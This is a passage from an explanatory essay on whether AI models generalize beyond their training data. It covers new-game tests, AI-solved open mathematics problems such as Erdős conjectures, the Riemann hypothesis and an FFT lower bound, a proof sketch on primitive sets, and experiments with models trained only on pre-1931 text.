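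We would expect this pattern if larger networks cope better with unfamiliar problems, while smaller ones can mostly keep up on problems that developers know how to train for. But it is weak evidence for the effect of size alone, because Anthropic may train its models differently and may have used different harness settings. Inkling 2 Small matches Sonnet on the first test and nearly matches it on the second, but scores 70 points lower on the third. High scores on the older tests are evidently a poor guide to whether a model can learn a new game.

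### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved math problems are new in a stronger sense than games, because a developer can generate practice games but can't put a proof in the training data if none exists.

Early in 2026, people used AI to settle around 100 of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. The first results needed careful checking for originality, because the models at first worked mostly as a "souped-up literature search", finding existing solutions to similar problems. In at least two cases, however, the model constructed an original proof, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026).

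In May, OpenAI disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid produces surprisingly many such pairs. If five steps along the grid count as one unit, an interior point can have 12 partners, because 3 steps one way and 4 the other also make a distance of exactly 5. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than n. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the proof technique and used it to disprove another major conjecture. The proof would probably have been less useful to them if it had only combined familiar techniques in a way that happened to fit one problem.

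In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, on fluid flow, in 88 hours. On October 6, the company published the same model's solutions to hundreds more problems. The results include a large step toward proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the relevant zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model excluded zeros from a strip of constant width, whereas mathematicians had only been able to exclude them from a region that kept narrowing with height. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a person would have received "an instant Fields Medal" for this. In November, AI helped to prove the full hypothesis.

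The October release also contained a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of n numbers into its frequencies. The direct method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, widely used since the 1960s, repeatedly splits the problem in half and takes about n log n steps, which for a million numbers is 20 rounds of a million steps. The new algorithm was very slightly faster than that. On November 24 OpenAI proved that, under the standard way of counting steps, about n√(log n) are enough and no algorithm can use fewer, as Andreas Maier describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026). Ignoring constant factors, that reduces the 20 rounds to about 4.5.

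The second half of that theorem is stronger evidence than the first. A lucky search might find a faster algorithm, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a machine can try huge numbers of cases.

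### What was new in one proof

One of the shorter results mixes old and new material. A set of whole numbers is called primitive if none of them divides another, like 6, 10 and 15. Each member a contributes 1/(a log a) to a sum, where log is the natural logarithm. For 6, 10 and 15, the sum is 0.093 + 0.043 + 0.025, or about 0.16. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum stays below the same fixed limit for every primitive set. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro answered a later question by proving that the sum is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as the smallest member grows.

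The proof relies on a fact from any textbook on number theory, that the logarithm of a number is the sum of the logarithms of its prime factors. For 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. One can picture the argument as a random walk:

1. From 12, the walker divides by 2, by 4 or by 3, with probabilities of log 2/log 12, log 2/log 12 and log 3/log 12. These are 28%, 28% and 44%, and the textbook fact guarantees that they add up to 1. The walker lands on 6, 3 or 4 and continues in the same way.
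2. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones. The walk can therefore visit at most one member of a primitive set, so the chances of visiting each member add up to at most 1.
3. If the walk begins at a suitably chosen random number far above the set, its chance of visiting a large number a is very close to 1/(a log a). The total is therefore at most about 1.

The argument used only known ideas, and a good student could follow it. Using these particular weights on this problem was new. Specialists had worked on such sets since 1935 and had always started differently. Jared Lichtman, who spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the solution belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

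The model did recombine material from its training data, as a defender of the distribution view can point out, but mathematicians also work this way, and experts had missed this recombination for decades. It is hard to describe as pattern matching in the precise sense of Chang and colleagues, where a learner swaps parts that have always given equal results. The weaker claim that models depend on a large stock of known facts and methods still holds, since the model could not have made this recombination without the textbook fact.

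### What the network did not do alone

Each of these proofs took more than one pass through a network. In the October release, OpenAI's model needed an average of about three hours of computing per solution. The company spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems including Navier-Stokes and Riemann, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Long reasoning lets a model try an approach, detect that it fails and return to an earlier idea. The breakthroughs came after a lower pretraining loss, but also after years of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

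OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and solved 372, or 9%, which is a very high rate for questions that had defeated experts. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* points out that the company has not revealed which problems the model failed to solve. A list of those failures would help settle the question more than another success would. If most of them needed new concepts, that would support the mixed view, but if they were scattered at random, more attempts might be enough.

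People contributed less to the solutions than one might expect. Most solutions, though not the partial result on Riemann, came from one prompt to solve the problem even if it was open. An academic suggested that the Navier-Stokes proof might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If he were right, that proof would be weaker evidence of original reasoning, but this would hardly affect the other results.

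Proof checkers such as Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, make results more reliable. A checker can't suggest ideas, but it can keep rejecting bad ones, so a system can try many. Of the 372 results, 127 came with a machine-checked proof. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all from a group without a machine-checked proof. A large team of agents can also do more than a single model. When Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 to write the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the usual setup completed 35% at most, while a team of 1,000 agents finished it in 30 hours.

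Mathematics is a favorable case because its questions are exact, a model can check its own work, and an attempt requires only computing. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses people who drew sweeping conclusions from Astra of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what holds for a part holds for the whole. The warning is fair for fields where answers are harder to verify, but it doesn't make the mathematics less original.

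### Models that stop at a date

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test that would control the training data much more strictly. A developer would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

Many of the parts of general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had noticed in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Mathematicians had worked out how to calculate in curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. A model that derived the theory from this material would therefore still be recombining known ideas, though on a grand scale and with the added idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Judges could check whether its theory gives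 the 43 arcseconds and predicts that starlight bends near the Sun by about twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911.

No model has passed this test, but a few groups have trained models only on text from before a cutoff date. The Ranke-4B project trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 80 billion tokens, mainly as a tool for historians, and the text for one version stops at 1913. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

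Researchers tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. They showed it some Python functions and gave it 100 attempts to write a new one. It succeeded only with very simple programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Larger versions did better than smaller ones, but all were far behind models trained on the modern web.

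The result partly supports both sides. The model generalized to an activity that did not exist when its training text was written, and increasing its size helped. But its success was limited, and familiarity with the subject helped much more than anything it could infer from the examples.

Old text is also scarce. At 20 tokens per parameter, 260 billion tokens are just enough for talkie's 13 billion parameters, while frontier models train on tens of trillions. A model might therefore fail Hassabis's test because it had too little training data. A success would be far more informative, provided that the data included nothing written after 1911. That is difficult to ensure, because old books are reprinted with new introductions and libraries record wrong dates. Some later text seems to have leaked into talkie's training data, since the model can produce a few facts about the Second World War.
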